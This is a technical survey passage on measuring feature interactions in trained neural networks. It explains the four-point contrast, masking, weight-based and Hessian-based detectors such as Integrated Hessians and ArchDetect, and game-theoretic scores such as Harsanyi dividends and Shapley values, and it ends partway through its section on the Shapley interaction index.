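# Detecting and quantifying feature interactions in trained neural networks

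## What a feature interaction is

A trained neural network is a function that takes in features, such as the words of a film review, and returns a number, such as a score for how favourable the review is. Two features interact when their joint effect on that number differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, "not" on its own lowers a review's score a little and "bad" lowers it a lot. Those effects add up to a large drop, but "not bad" is mild praise. Researchers measure interactions to explain single predictions and to learn whether people can understand a network by examining its pieces one at a time.

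Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, trace the idea of a feature interaction to two statisticians: Ronald Fisher, who in 1925 built the analysis of variance on decades of crop records from the Rothamsted research station, and John Tukey, who in 1949 singled out non-additivity as the mark of an interaction. A field trial that varies fertiliser and water one at a time cannot show whether fertiliser works better on wet ground; some plots have to get both. The same holds for a network's input features, although running a network on an altered input usually takes seconds rather than a season.

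### Additive and non-additive outputs

An additive model, in its simplest form, is a sum of functions that each take one feature:

f(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂)

An additive function can be nonlinear, since g₁ and g₂ can take any shape, but the effect of changing x₁ can't depend on the value of x₂. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give one of the simplest examples of a non-additive function, a regression with the terms w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂. The first two terms are main effects, the parts of the output that depend on one feature alone, and the product term is an interaction.

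Features can interact without being multiplied together. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) gives the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂). ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 when x₂ is 0, but doesn't change it when x₂ is −1. A single unit of an ordinary network can therefore make two features interact, and it would be surprising to find a useful network with no interactions. The open questions are how strong the interactions are and how many features they involve.

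More generally, a function contains an interaction among a set of features if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of the set. The order of the interaction is the number of features in the set, so a pair has order two, and interactions above order two are called higher-order. Every interaction of order three contains interacting pairs, because if a function could be split into one part without x₁ and another without x₂, the same split would rule out an interaction in any larger set containing both.

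### The four-point contrast

To measure a pair, a researcher needs the network's output in four conditions. Here they are for "not bad", with invented scores.

| Words kept | Score |
| --- | --- |
| neither | 0 |
| "not" only | −1 |
| "bad" only | −2 |
| both | +1 |

The four-point contrast combines them:

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither) = 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = +4

An additive network with these single-word scores would have given the phrase a score of −3. The actual score is +1, so the contrast is 4. Looking at "bad" alone gives the same number, because the word changes the score by −2 when it stands alone and by +2 when it follows "not", a difference of 4.

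Tsang and colleagues illustrate the formula geometrically. The four conditions are the corners of a rectangle, and the output is a height above each corner. If a flat plane passes through all four heights, the contrast is zero and the two features do not interact on these values. Otherwise, the size of the contrast measures how far the heights depart from a plane. As the rectangle shrinks, the contrast divided by the lengths of the rectangle's two sides becomes the second derivative of the output with respect to the two inputs. Measures based on derivatives and measures based on removing features therefore start from the same quantity, which derivatives take over small steps and feature removal takes over large ones.

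The contrast can also be negative. If a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise (XOR), its contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) uses a network of this kind to show what single-feature scores leave out. Integrated Gradients, a common method of dividing a prediction among single features, gave identical scores to the input with both features off and the input with both on. An interaction score distinguishes the two inputs because it is negative when both features are on, which shows that the interaction cancels their positive effects.

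The same researchers ran the sentence "this movie was not bad" through two real classifiers. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that they had fine-tuned on film reviews, predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence. A convolutional network trained from scratch predicted a negative one with 97.6% confidence. "Not" and "bad" had a positive interaction in DistilBERT, while the convolutional network showed mostly negative interactions, in pairs such as "movie" and "bad". Both classifiers received the same sentence, so the example shows that an interaction is a property of a particular trained network. A single sentence is weak evidence about how either classifier behaves in general.

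### Masking and the value function

Computing the scores for "neither" and "only" requires removing words from the input. Most networks cannot run with features missing, so researchers mask a feature by replacing it with a stand-in value. The value function maps each set of kept features to the network's output when the rest are masked.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", treating each of its six words as a feature. A masked word is replaced with the model's special token for missing words. The value function is the logit of the positive class, the log-odds score that a classifier turns into a probability. Masking "never" changes the classification to negative. Methods that score one word at a time give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although these words usually count against a film, and miss the double negative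 that explains those scores. Text generation has no class logit, so *SPEX* instead measures how probable the model's original answer remains after part of the prompt is removed.

The stand-in may come from a single fixed baseline, such as a blank token or a black image, or from a reference distribution of other inputs. This choice affects the result enough to need separate treatment, and Enouen and Liu report that researchers still disagree about it.

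The procedure also works for features other than words. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, apply it to segments of a prompt, to training examples, and to internal components such as attention heads, the units through which a language model moves information between words. Masking a word requires one run of the model, whereas masking a training example requires retraining the model without it.

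### How many interactions there could be

A set of n features has 2ⁿ subsets. For 20 features that is 1,048,576 subsets, or 1,048,555 possible interactions after excluding the empty set and the 20 single features. Only 190 of them are pairs. According to Kang and colleagues, a standard benchmark for interaction methods went no higher than 20 features, and their own method was meant for inputs of around 1,000. At that size there are 499,500 pairs, and the number of subsets has more than 300 digits, which is too many to measure. Any statement about the interactions in a large network must therefore either be limited to low orders or assume something that lets the search skip most of the candidates.

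Measuring the interaction of even one pair takes more work than the "not bad" table suggests, because the contrast can change with the rest of the input. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu give the example of a cat classifier that needs to see ear, nose and fur together. Suppose it outputs 1 when all three are visible and 0 otherwise. The contrast for ear and nose is then 0 when the fur is masked, because all four outputs are 0, and 1 when the fur is visible. The third-order contrast for ear, nose and fur is the difference between these two contrasts, which is 1. Higher-order contrasts are computed the same way, by taking the lower-order contrast with the added feature present and subtracting the same contrast with it absent.

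In an input of 20 features, a pair has 2¹⁸, or 262,144, contexts, because each of the other 18 features can be kept or masked. One can average over all the contexts, sample them, or pick one by convention. The contrast with every other feature masked is the Harsanyi dividend of cooperative game theory. Tsang and colleagues use two contexts, one with the rest of the input intact and one with it masked, and take the mean of the squared contrasts. They assume that larger mixtures of real and masked features create no interactions of their own. That seems fair for blanked-out words but is harder to accept for photographs, where a blacked-out patch has edges that a network may respond to.

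### Detection, strength and credit

Under this definition, two features interact if the contrast is nonzero in any context. In a trained network the contrast will rarely be exactly zero, so in practice detection needs a threshold. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026), for instance, counts two pixels as interacting when the second derivative of a class logit exceeds a value that the user sets. As stated, the rule counts only positive derivatives, so it would miss a pair of pixels whose effects cancel. Lowering the threshold increases the number of interactions detected for the same network and image.

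The strength of an interaction is the size of its effect on the output, under a stated measure. In the "not bad" example, the strength is 4, in logits if the scores are in logits. A strength value means little without its measure, context and units, and strong interactions reported in two papers may not be comparable.

Crediting an interaction with part of a single prediction is a further step, and researchers disagree about how to do it. Suppose a review contains "bad" and "awful", each word alone scores −2, the two together score −3, and the fully masked review scores 0. The contrast is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1, which is positive because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. Tsang and colleagues object to methods that would then display "bad, awful" as a positive contribution to the review, a result readers would reject. They use the contrast only to find the group, then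 credit the group with its whole joint effect, which is the output with only the group kept minus the output with everything masked, or −3 in this example.

Janizek and colleagues instead want main effects and interactions to add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, so that a reader can see the scale of each. The contrast meets this requirement, with sums of −1 − 2 + 4 = +1 for "not bad" and −2 − 2 + 1 = −3 for "bad, awful". Joint effects add up only if the groups do not overlap, which is why Tsang and colleagues merge overlapping groups. In a long text with many interacting pairs, the merged groups could become too large to be informative. The contrast and the joint effect are both correct, but they describe different things. The contrast is the relevant number for the order and strength of interactions, since a joint effect of −3 could also occur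 in a network with no interactions.

### One input or a whole distribution

The examples so far use local measures, which concern a single input. Global measures describe the network over a distribution of inputs. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two global versions. In one, the value of a set of features is how much the output varies across inputs when only those features are known. In the other, the value is how well the network predicts the right answers from those features alone.

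Local and global results can differ substantially for the same network. Suppose a network outputs x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with a baseline of zero for both features. The local contrast is 2x₁x₂, which is 12 at the input (3, 2) and 0 at (3, 0), even though the formula, and therefore the interaction, is the same everywhere. Conversely, a phrase that appears in one review in ten thousand can decide the verdict on that review and still account for almost none of the variance across all reviews. Interactions can therefore be weak on average but decisive in particular cases, which matter more to someone checking a network for rare failures.

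### Whether the parts predict the whole

If the 20 features of an input do not interact, 21 numbers, one for the fully masked input and one for each feature, predict the output for all 1,048,576 ways of masking it. If the features interact only in pairs, 211 numbers are enough. If interactions of every order matter, a full description needs as many numbers as there are outputs.

A large research programme depends on being near the short end of that scale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's aim as splitting a network into parts, studying the parts in isolation, then forming and testing hypotheses about what each does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states that this requires the network's internal activity to break down into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of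 other features. It says people can reason about a model "without fitting the whole thing in our heads" only if this condition holds.

Their condition concerns only meaning, so an internal feature could stand for negation in every sentence and still have an effect on the output that depends on whether the feature for "bad" is active. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested for this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a sum of many features, only a few of them active at once. They then removed subsets of these features to see whether the single effects added up. The single effects explained most of the change in behaviour in many settings, but never all of it. Adding the effects of pairs improved the predicted ranking of feature combinations in all 18 of the main comparisons.

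### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree partly over what to measure. Some work from the network's weights and derivatives, as Janizek and colleagues do. Others treat features as players in a cooperative game and measure the surplus that a group produces beyond what its smaller subgroups produce. A third approach, which goes back to Fisher, divides the variance of the output into shares for main effects and interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, for a single input and a fixed masking rule, the game-theoretic surplus of a group equals the effect that the statistical decomposition assigns to it.

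Kang and colleagues also claim that only a few of a network's possible interactions have much influence on its output, and that those few usually involve fewer than five features. If they are right, searching the 2ⁿ subsets is no longer hopeless, and we have a fairly good chance of understanding networks from their parts.

An opposing view is that the number of interactions depends on how one counts them. If an interaction is measured as a group's surplus over its subgroups, with masked features contributing nothing, the cat classifier has one interaction, among ear, nose and fur. Kang and colleagues instead write functions as weighted sums of parities, each of which depends only on whether the number of features present in a group is odd or even. Written this way, the same classifier has four interactions of equal weight: the three pairs and the triple.

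## Measuring interactions from weights and derivatives

Masking needs more runs of the network for every interaction it tests. A researcher with access to the network's weights can avoid many of those runs by looking for places inside the network where features combine, or by computing how the output curves as two inputs change together.

### Features that meet at a hidden unit

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*, start from the connections in a fully connected network. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and the output is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. Summing creates no interactions, so two features x₁ and x₂ can interact only if some hidden unit receives signals from both, directly or through earlier layers. Otherwise, the output is the sum of a part that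 doesn't depend on x₁ and a part that doesn't depend on x₂.

In most trained networks nearly every weight is nonzero, so all the features meet in the first layer and this fact rules nothing out. The method that Tsang and colleagues propose, Neural Interaction Detection, gives each meeting a strength. For a set of features I at first-layer unit i, it is

ωᵢ(I) = zᵢ × min |wᵢⱼ|, with the minimum over the features j in I

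Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from feature j into the unit, and zᵢ is the unit's influence on the output. To compute zᵢ, one multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adds up the products. The result is an upper bound on how fast the output can change with the unit's value. If a unit has influence 2 and weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three features, the first two features score 1.6 as a pair, and all three score 0.2 as a triple. The minimum gives zero to any set that includes a feature with zero weight into the unit. Tsang and colleagues also tried five other averages, and the minimum ranked the most true interactions ahead of the first false one.

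The algorithm searches greedily. At each unit, it sorts the features by absolute weight and proposes the top two, the top three and so on, then adds up each set's scores across units. With a first layer of 140 units, the size used in the experiments, it would propose at most 5,460 of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible sets of 40 features.

For the main test, Tsang and colleagues trained networks on data from ten synthetic functions of ten features and ranked all 45 feature pairs. They scored each ranking by AUC, the chance that a truly interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Neural Interaction Detection averaged 0.92. Additive Groves, a much slower method that compares regression trees with and without each interaction, averaged 0.87, and the classical two-way analysis of variance averaged 0.72.

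These scores compare the ranking with the function that generated the data, which may differ from what the network learned. One of the ten functions contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), a three-way interaction. A network with separate branches for main effects approximated this term with a separate curve for each feature, and the method's AUC on that function fell to 0.70. This counts as a failure on the benchmark, but the method's low scores for pairs of these three features were a fair description of that network.

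The method is less reliable at identifying the order of an interaction. The function x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ contains only pairwise interactions, but Tsang and colleagues report that their algorithm often mistakes such a group of pairs for a single interaction of order three. On a letter-recognition dataset with 16 features, it returned one interaction containing all 16, which could be a real interaction of order 16 or many overlapping pairwise interactions.

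### One function, two scores

Janizek and colleagues object that two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have very different first layers, and so get different scores. An example that Tsang and colleagues give of later layers cancelling earlier ones makes the point:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + x₂

The function x₁ + x₂ is additive, so its features don't interact, but their interaction score depends on how the network computes the sum. With two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), both features enter both units with weights of size 1. Each unit has influence 1, so the pair scores 2. With four units, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), no unit receives both features, so the pair scores 0.

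Tsang and colleagues train their networks with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which removes many unneeded connections. The penalty would not help here because it favors the misleading network, whose absolute weights sum to 6, over the other, whose absolute weights sum to 8. The separate branches for main effects do help, because they let the network model additive parts outside the shared layers. On a function where the plain network had represented main effects as interactions, adding the branches raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.996. But this requires training a new network, so it suits researchers studying a dataset better than those who have to explain an existing model.

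Using more of the network's connections barely changes detection performance. In *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, Liu, Song and colleagues gradually lower a threshold on the weights. They record the threshold at which a group of features first connects to the output and the threshold at which another feature joins the group, and take the gap between the two thresholds as the group's interaction strength. On the same ten functions and the same trained networks, their method averaged an AUC of 0.957 and Neural Interaction Detection averaged 0.951, a difference far smaller than the spread between functions. Both methods were sensitive to the strength of the weight penalty, as one would expect of scores that depend on how a network implements its function.

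### The Hessian and the ReLU problem

Derivatives avoid this objection because they depend only on the function the network computes. The Hessian at an input contains the second derivatives of the output for every pair of features. Each off-diagonal entry measures how fast the output's slope in one feature changes as the other feature increases. If the network is additive in the two features, that entry is zero at every input.

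The converse fails for ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its output consists of flat facets joined at creases. Slopes are constant within a facet, so every second derivative there is zero. The second derivative does not exist at a crease, but an input almost never lands exactly on one. For instance, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has a zero Hessian at every point off the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. Its two features still interact, as the earlier example showed, but only through steps large enough to cross the crease.

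Smooth networks can have a similar problem. Janizek and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, and its output was nearly flat around each of the four data points. The Hessian was zero at all four, although computing XOR requires an interaction. The Hessian measures only local curvature, so it misses how the output changes between the baseline and the input.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues deal with this by accumulating second derivatives along a path. They begin with Integrated Gradients, which gives feature i the credit

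φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the input and x′ the baseline. As α runs from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from baseline to input, and the integral averages the slope for feature i along the way. The credits satisfy completeness: they add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The credit φᵢ is itself a differentiable function of the input, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to it and ask how much of feature i's credit is due to feature j. For two different features, differentiating φᵢ with respect to xⱼ turns the slope inside the integral into a second derivative and brings out a factor α, by the chain rule. The second application evaluates this at points a fraction β of the way along the line. That shrinks the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) to β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and moves the point of evaluation to x′ + αβ(x − x′). The result is the Integrated Hessians formula:

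Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ has an extra term containing the first derivative, because φᵢ depends on xᵢ through the factor in front of its integral as well:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα dβ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ² dα dβ

Completeness carries over to the table, so each row adds up to φᵢ and the whole table adds up to f(x) − f(x′). In the XOR network with both features on, each diagonal entry is 5.48 and each cross entry is −5.48. The four entries add up to zero because the output is the same with both features on as with both off.

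For ReLU networks, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU after training with SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

This β is a separate constant that sets the sharpness. A large β keeps the function close to ReLU, and a small one spreads each crease over a wider band, which makes the integral easier to compute. The measured network then differs slightly from the trained one. Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that outputs and first-order credits change little, but second derivatives are more sensitive to the shape of a crease. Mehrotra and colleagues found that SoftPlus produced noisy interaction patterns in image classifiers and switched to another smooth substitute.

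The formula also needs a baseline. When no single baseline is a natural choice, Expected Hessians averages the same quantity over baselines drawn from the training data, with α and β drawn at random. On synthetic data made of products of features, this method identified the interactions better than any single baseline Janizek and colleagues tried.

### The product of two features

For the simplest interaction, f = x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero for both features, the method peculiarly gives the diagonal entries the same value as the cross entries. The mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, so each cross entry is the integral of αβ over the unit square, which is 1/4. On the diagonal, the second derivative with respect to x₁ alone is zero, but the slope for x₁ is x₂, which equals αβ at the point of evaluation. The diagonal entry for x₁ is therefore the same integral, 1/4,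 and by symmetry so is the entry for x₂.

The four entries sum to the output, 1. The two cross entries make up half of it, and the other half goes to what Janizek and colleagues call the main effects of x₁ and x₂. But with the baseline at zero, neither feature has any effect alone. The four-point contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so by that measure the interaction accounts for the whole output.

In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue that this violates a reasonable requirement. They define a pure interaction as a function that varies with every feature in a set and no others, and that is zero whenever any feature in the set is at its baseline; the product x₁x₂ is an example. In their view, a method that reports pairs should assign a pure interaction of two features to the pair and nothing to the individual features.

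The share of the output that Integrated Hessians leaves out of the cross entries is half for x₁x₂, but it varies with the function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that for x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ with a zero baseline, the cross entries receive 2ab/(a + b)² of the output. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ that is about 2%, and the other 98% goes to x₁ alone, even though the function is zero whenever x₂ is. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which has a crease, is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 if either feature returns to zero. When SoftPlus is used in place of ReLU, the cross entries approach a total of 0.35 as SoftPlus approaches ReLU. All of these functions have a contrast of 1 at (1, 1), so Integrated Hessians would rank them by the shape of the function rather than by the size of the joint effect.

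The method can be defended as answering a different question, namely where a feature's Integrated Gradients credit comes from. For the product at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a credit of 1/2. That credit grows equally with x₁ and x₂, so it is sensible to divide it into two quarters. The unequal division of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ is also reasonable, because doubling x₁ changes the output far more than doubling x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves prefer Integrated Gradients' division of that function to an equal split between the features.

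Integrated Hessians assigns part of x₁x₂ to the individual features, which is a defect when measuring interaction strength because x₁x₂ has no main effects relative to a zero baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this by first giving single features and pairs their exact contrasts, with everything else at the baseline, and then using Integrated Hessians only for the remainder. Their method assigns all of x₁x₂ to the pair, but it requires masking again, with one extra run of the network for each pair.

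Neither version records three-way interactions, because the table has entries only for single features and pairs. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), Integrated Hessians assigns 2/9 to each of the three pairs and 1/9 to each feature. A network with only main effects and pairwise interactions could produce the same table.

### Tests with known interactions

Janizek and colleagues compared methods on simulated data with ten features. The label was a weighted sum of 20 pair interactions, and a small network explained more than 99% of its variance. For each method, they replaced the label terms for its highest-ranked interactions with noise, then retrained the network. The error should rise faster for a better method. They repeated this for five kinds of interaction: products, maxima, minima, and the hyperbolic tangent and cosine of a sum. Integrated Hessians beat Neural Interaction Detection, the plain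 input Hessian, ArchDetect and one other heuristic on all five, and it matched the Shapley interaction indices from cooperative game theory.

Integrated Hessians was also much faster than those indices. With 500 features and 1,000 inputs, estimating a Shapley index from only 200 samples would have taken about 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians needs second derivatives at fewer than 300 points per input, often about 50, and graphics processors can compute them in parallel.

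However, the benchmark could not have exposed the problem with products, because all 20 interactions in a given test had the same form. A method that assigns only half of every product to the pair still ranks the products correctly. A test that mixed x₁x₂ with higher powers would have been harder. The labels also contained no interactions above order two.

### ArchDetect and the dispute over what to measure

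ArchDetect uses differences instead of derivatives, so creases cause it no trouble and it needs only the network's outputs. Tsang and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the detection half of a system called Archipelago. Its score for features i and j is the average of squared contrasts over two contexts described earlier:

ω̄ᵢⱼ = ½ [Δᵢⱼ(other features intact)² + Δᵢⱼ(other features masked)²]

where Δᵢⱼ is the four-point contrast. The full formula divides each contrast by the distances that the two features move, but Tsang and colleagues set those distances to 1 for text and images. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) the score is 1. For ear and nose in the earlier cat classifier, it is ½(1 + 0) = ½. Squaring keeps positive and negative contrasts from cancelling, but it discards the sign and makes a contrast twice as large count four times as much.

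The number of runs grows with the square of the number of features. ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs to recover larger interactions.

Testing only two contexts can miss part of an interaction. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are present and x₃ and x₄ are masked. ArchDetect finds the pair x₁, x₂ when the other features are masked and the pair x₃, x₄ when they are intact. Neither context shows any of the four pairs that link the two halves, so the method reports two separate pairs instead of one four-way interaction. Tsang and colleagues rely on their assumption about mixtures of real and masked features to rule out such cases. For a BERT sentiment classifier and a ResNet152 image classifier, they found that adding a third, randomly chosen context changed the list of top pairs much less than adding the second had.

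Tsang and colleagues tested the methods on four synthetic functions of 40 features. Three contained AND conditions, some of which required 20 features to have particular values. ArchDetect ranked the pairs perfectly on all four functions. On the three with AND conditions, Neural Interaction Detection scored between 0.54 and 0.56, and the Shapley interaction index scored about 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Integrated Hessians was perfect on the fourth, a sum of products, but did not apply to the others, which have no useful derivatives. Tsang and colleagues chose these functions to suit ArchDetect's two contexts. A pair inside a 20-feature AND shows a contrast only when the other 18 features all have the right values, which happens in about one in 262,144 random contexts.

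Each group's method therefore performed best on that group's own benchmark. They disagree more sharply about a third comparison, in which Tsang and colleagues tested how well different methods' scores for phrases matched human ratings of how positive the phrases are. The correlation was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, the half of Archipelago that credits a group of features with its joint effect, and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians.

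Janizek and colleagues called the comparison faulty. They prove that ArchAttribute's score equals the Group Shapley value, a measure of a group's total contribution, whenever the group does not interact with anything outside it. Their own method instead measures how far a pair departs from additivity. They are right about the test, because even a perfect measure of non-additivity would give phrases such as "bad, awful" a positive score and so do badly against those ratings. They accept that both quantities can be useful, and chose ArchDetect rather than ArchAttribute for their own comparisons.

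### Hessians for images and for training

The full Hessian is very large for image classifiers, since a 224 by 224 image has more than a billion pairs of pixels. H-Sets (Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) computes only the parts it needs. It first divides the image into regions with an off-the-shelf segmentation model. In each region, it starts with the pixel that has the most credit under Integrated Gradients and adds the pixels whose second derivative with that pixel exceeds a threshold. If the set is still too small, it continues from the added pixel with the strongest interaction. By default, it builds five sets of up to 2,000 pixels each for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

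H-Sets uses the Hessian only to choose the pixels, because the Hessian can vanish where the output is flat. It scores a set by adding up absolute slopes along a path from baseline to input, in the direction of the set and of randomly chosen subsets. Mehrotra and colleagues relate this score to the Harsanyi dividend, but a dividend subtracts the effects of smaller subsets, while their sampling formula only adds non-negative terms. The score is therefore closer to a set's joint effect than to its interaction.

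H-Sets was tested by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels and measuring how much accuracy fell. On four ImageNet classifiers, H-Sets scored between 0.26 and 0.38 (higher is better), while Integrated Gradients, which ignores interactions, scored between 0.06 and 0.30. On a dataset of bird photographs, H-Sets scored only slightly higher, at 0.60 to 0.65 compared with 0.56 to 0.61.

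It isn't clear how much the second derivatives contribute to this. Raising the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 left the score between 0.37 and 0.41, with no trend. Mehrotra and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it would also happen if the choice of interacting pixels hardly mattered. The starting pixel mattered more. Choosing it at random lowered the score on all eight combinations of classifier and dataset, in one case from 0.65 to 0.50. A control that kept the regions and starting pixels but picked the remaining pixels at random would help separate the two explanations. The procedure checks only pairs, so a set of 2,000 pixels is not evidence of an interaction of order 2,000.

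Averaging over a dataset turns the Hessian into a global measure. Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, give each feature an interaction score equal to the sum, over all other features, of the average absolute second derivative:

Xᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ E |∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ|

The method also replaces ReLU with SoftPlus and rescales the inputs so that features in different units are comparable. Because the score uses curvature only at the data points, not along a path, it can still miss interactions in flat regions, as in the XOR network.

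They add a record of the score during training. In a synthetic loan dataset with one designed interaction, a network that eventually explained 99% of the variance learned a simple main effect first. The interaction scores of the two relevant features stayed low for about 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose steeply. A smaller network explained only 25% of the variance and never showed the designed pattern. One synthetic example cannot establish a general order of learning, but it shows that a network's interactions can change greatly during training.

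A network that fits its data well can also contain interactions that are absent from the data. In *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026) trained several kinds of network on a standard synthetic function of ten features, in which only one of the 45 pairs interacts. To measure each pair's interaction, they averaged the absolute four-point contrast over many inputs and reference points. An ordinary ReLU network made a typical error of 0.17 on a target that can range from 0 to 30, yet only 31.0% of its measured interaction strength fell on the true pair. The remaining 69% was spread over the 44 pairs that do not interact, an average of 1.6% each. A network with units that multiply their inputs had less than half the error and 60.7% of its interaction strength on the true pair.

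## Measuring interactions as surplus in a cooperative game

Masking features turns a network into a cooperative game. The features are the players, any set of unmasked features is a coalition, and the value function v gives the coalition's payoff.

Like ArchDetect, this approach needs only the network's outputs, but it covers interactions of every order. However, a complete calculation for n features takes 2ⁿ runs of the network. There are also several reasonable ways to summarise the result, and they can give conflicting answers for the same pair of features.

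### Harsanyi dividends

The Harsanyi dividend of a set T is an alternating sum over all its subsets L, including the empty set and T itself:

a(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) v(L)

The dividend of a pair is the four-point contrast with every other feature masked. For a larger set T, it is the surplus left in v(T) after subtracting the dividends of all smaller subsets of T.

The rest of this section uses the game v = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + 3x₁x₂x₃, where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is masked.

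| Features kept | Output | Dividend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 − 3 − 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 3 |

The nonzero dividends, 1, 2 and 3, are the coefficients in the formula. The same is true of any function of on/off inputs, because there is exactly one way to write it as a weighted sum of products of those inputs, and the weights are its dividends.

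The dividends of all subsets add up to the output on the full input. To see why, write out the sum of a(T) over every subset T of the full feature set N, and collect the terms that contain a particular v(L). That output appears once for every T that contains L, with the sign (−1)^(|T| − |L|). If m features lie outside L, there are C(m, j) ways to add j of them to L, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. The total coefficient of v(L) is therefore

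Σⱼ C(m, j)(−1)ʲ = (1 − 1)ᵐ

The coefficient of v(L) is 0 whenever m is at least 1. Only L = N has m = 0 and a coefficient of 1, so the dividends sum to v(N). The same argument works for any smaller set S, so the dividends of the subsets of S sum to v(S). A full list of dividends therefore reproduces the network's output on every masked input.

There are two main reasons for passing the dividends of large sets down to smaller ones. The list of dividends has 2ⁿ entries, and each entry describes only one context. For example, the dividend of features 1 and 2 is 2, but their contrast is 6 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 5 when feature 3 is kept. In a long text, the dividend of two words is their contrast with every other word masked, an input unlike any the network normally receives.

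### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution passes everything down to single features. Add the features one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. The average credit over all orders is the feature's Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [t!(n − t − 1)!/n!] · [v(T with i) − v(T)], over all sets T without i

where t is the size of T. The formula has a simple meaning in terms of dividends. The dividend of a set enters the output when the last member of the set arrives, and every member is equally likely to be last, so each receives an equal share. In the example, feature 1 gets 1 + 2/2 + 3/3 = 3, feature 2 gets 2/2 + 3/3 = 2, and feature 3 gets 3/3 = 1.

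Shapley values are the only scores for single features that satisfy four axioms:

- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the scores for each.
- **Symmetry:** features that play interchangeable roles get equal scores.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the output with everything kept minus the output with everything masked.

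Shapley values contain no information about interactions. The additive game 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ also has Shapley values of 3, 2 and 1.

All four axioms extend naturally to scores for sets of features, but Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that the axioms no longer determine those scores uniquely. Every proposal for scoring interactions therefore has to add a requirement, and some also drop an axiom.

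### Three ways to score a pair

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed the Shapley interaction index in 1999. It treats the members of a set S as one fused player, adds the players in random order, and averages the contrast of S over the features that happen to arrive before it:

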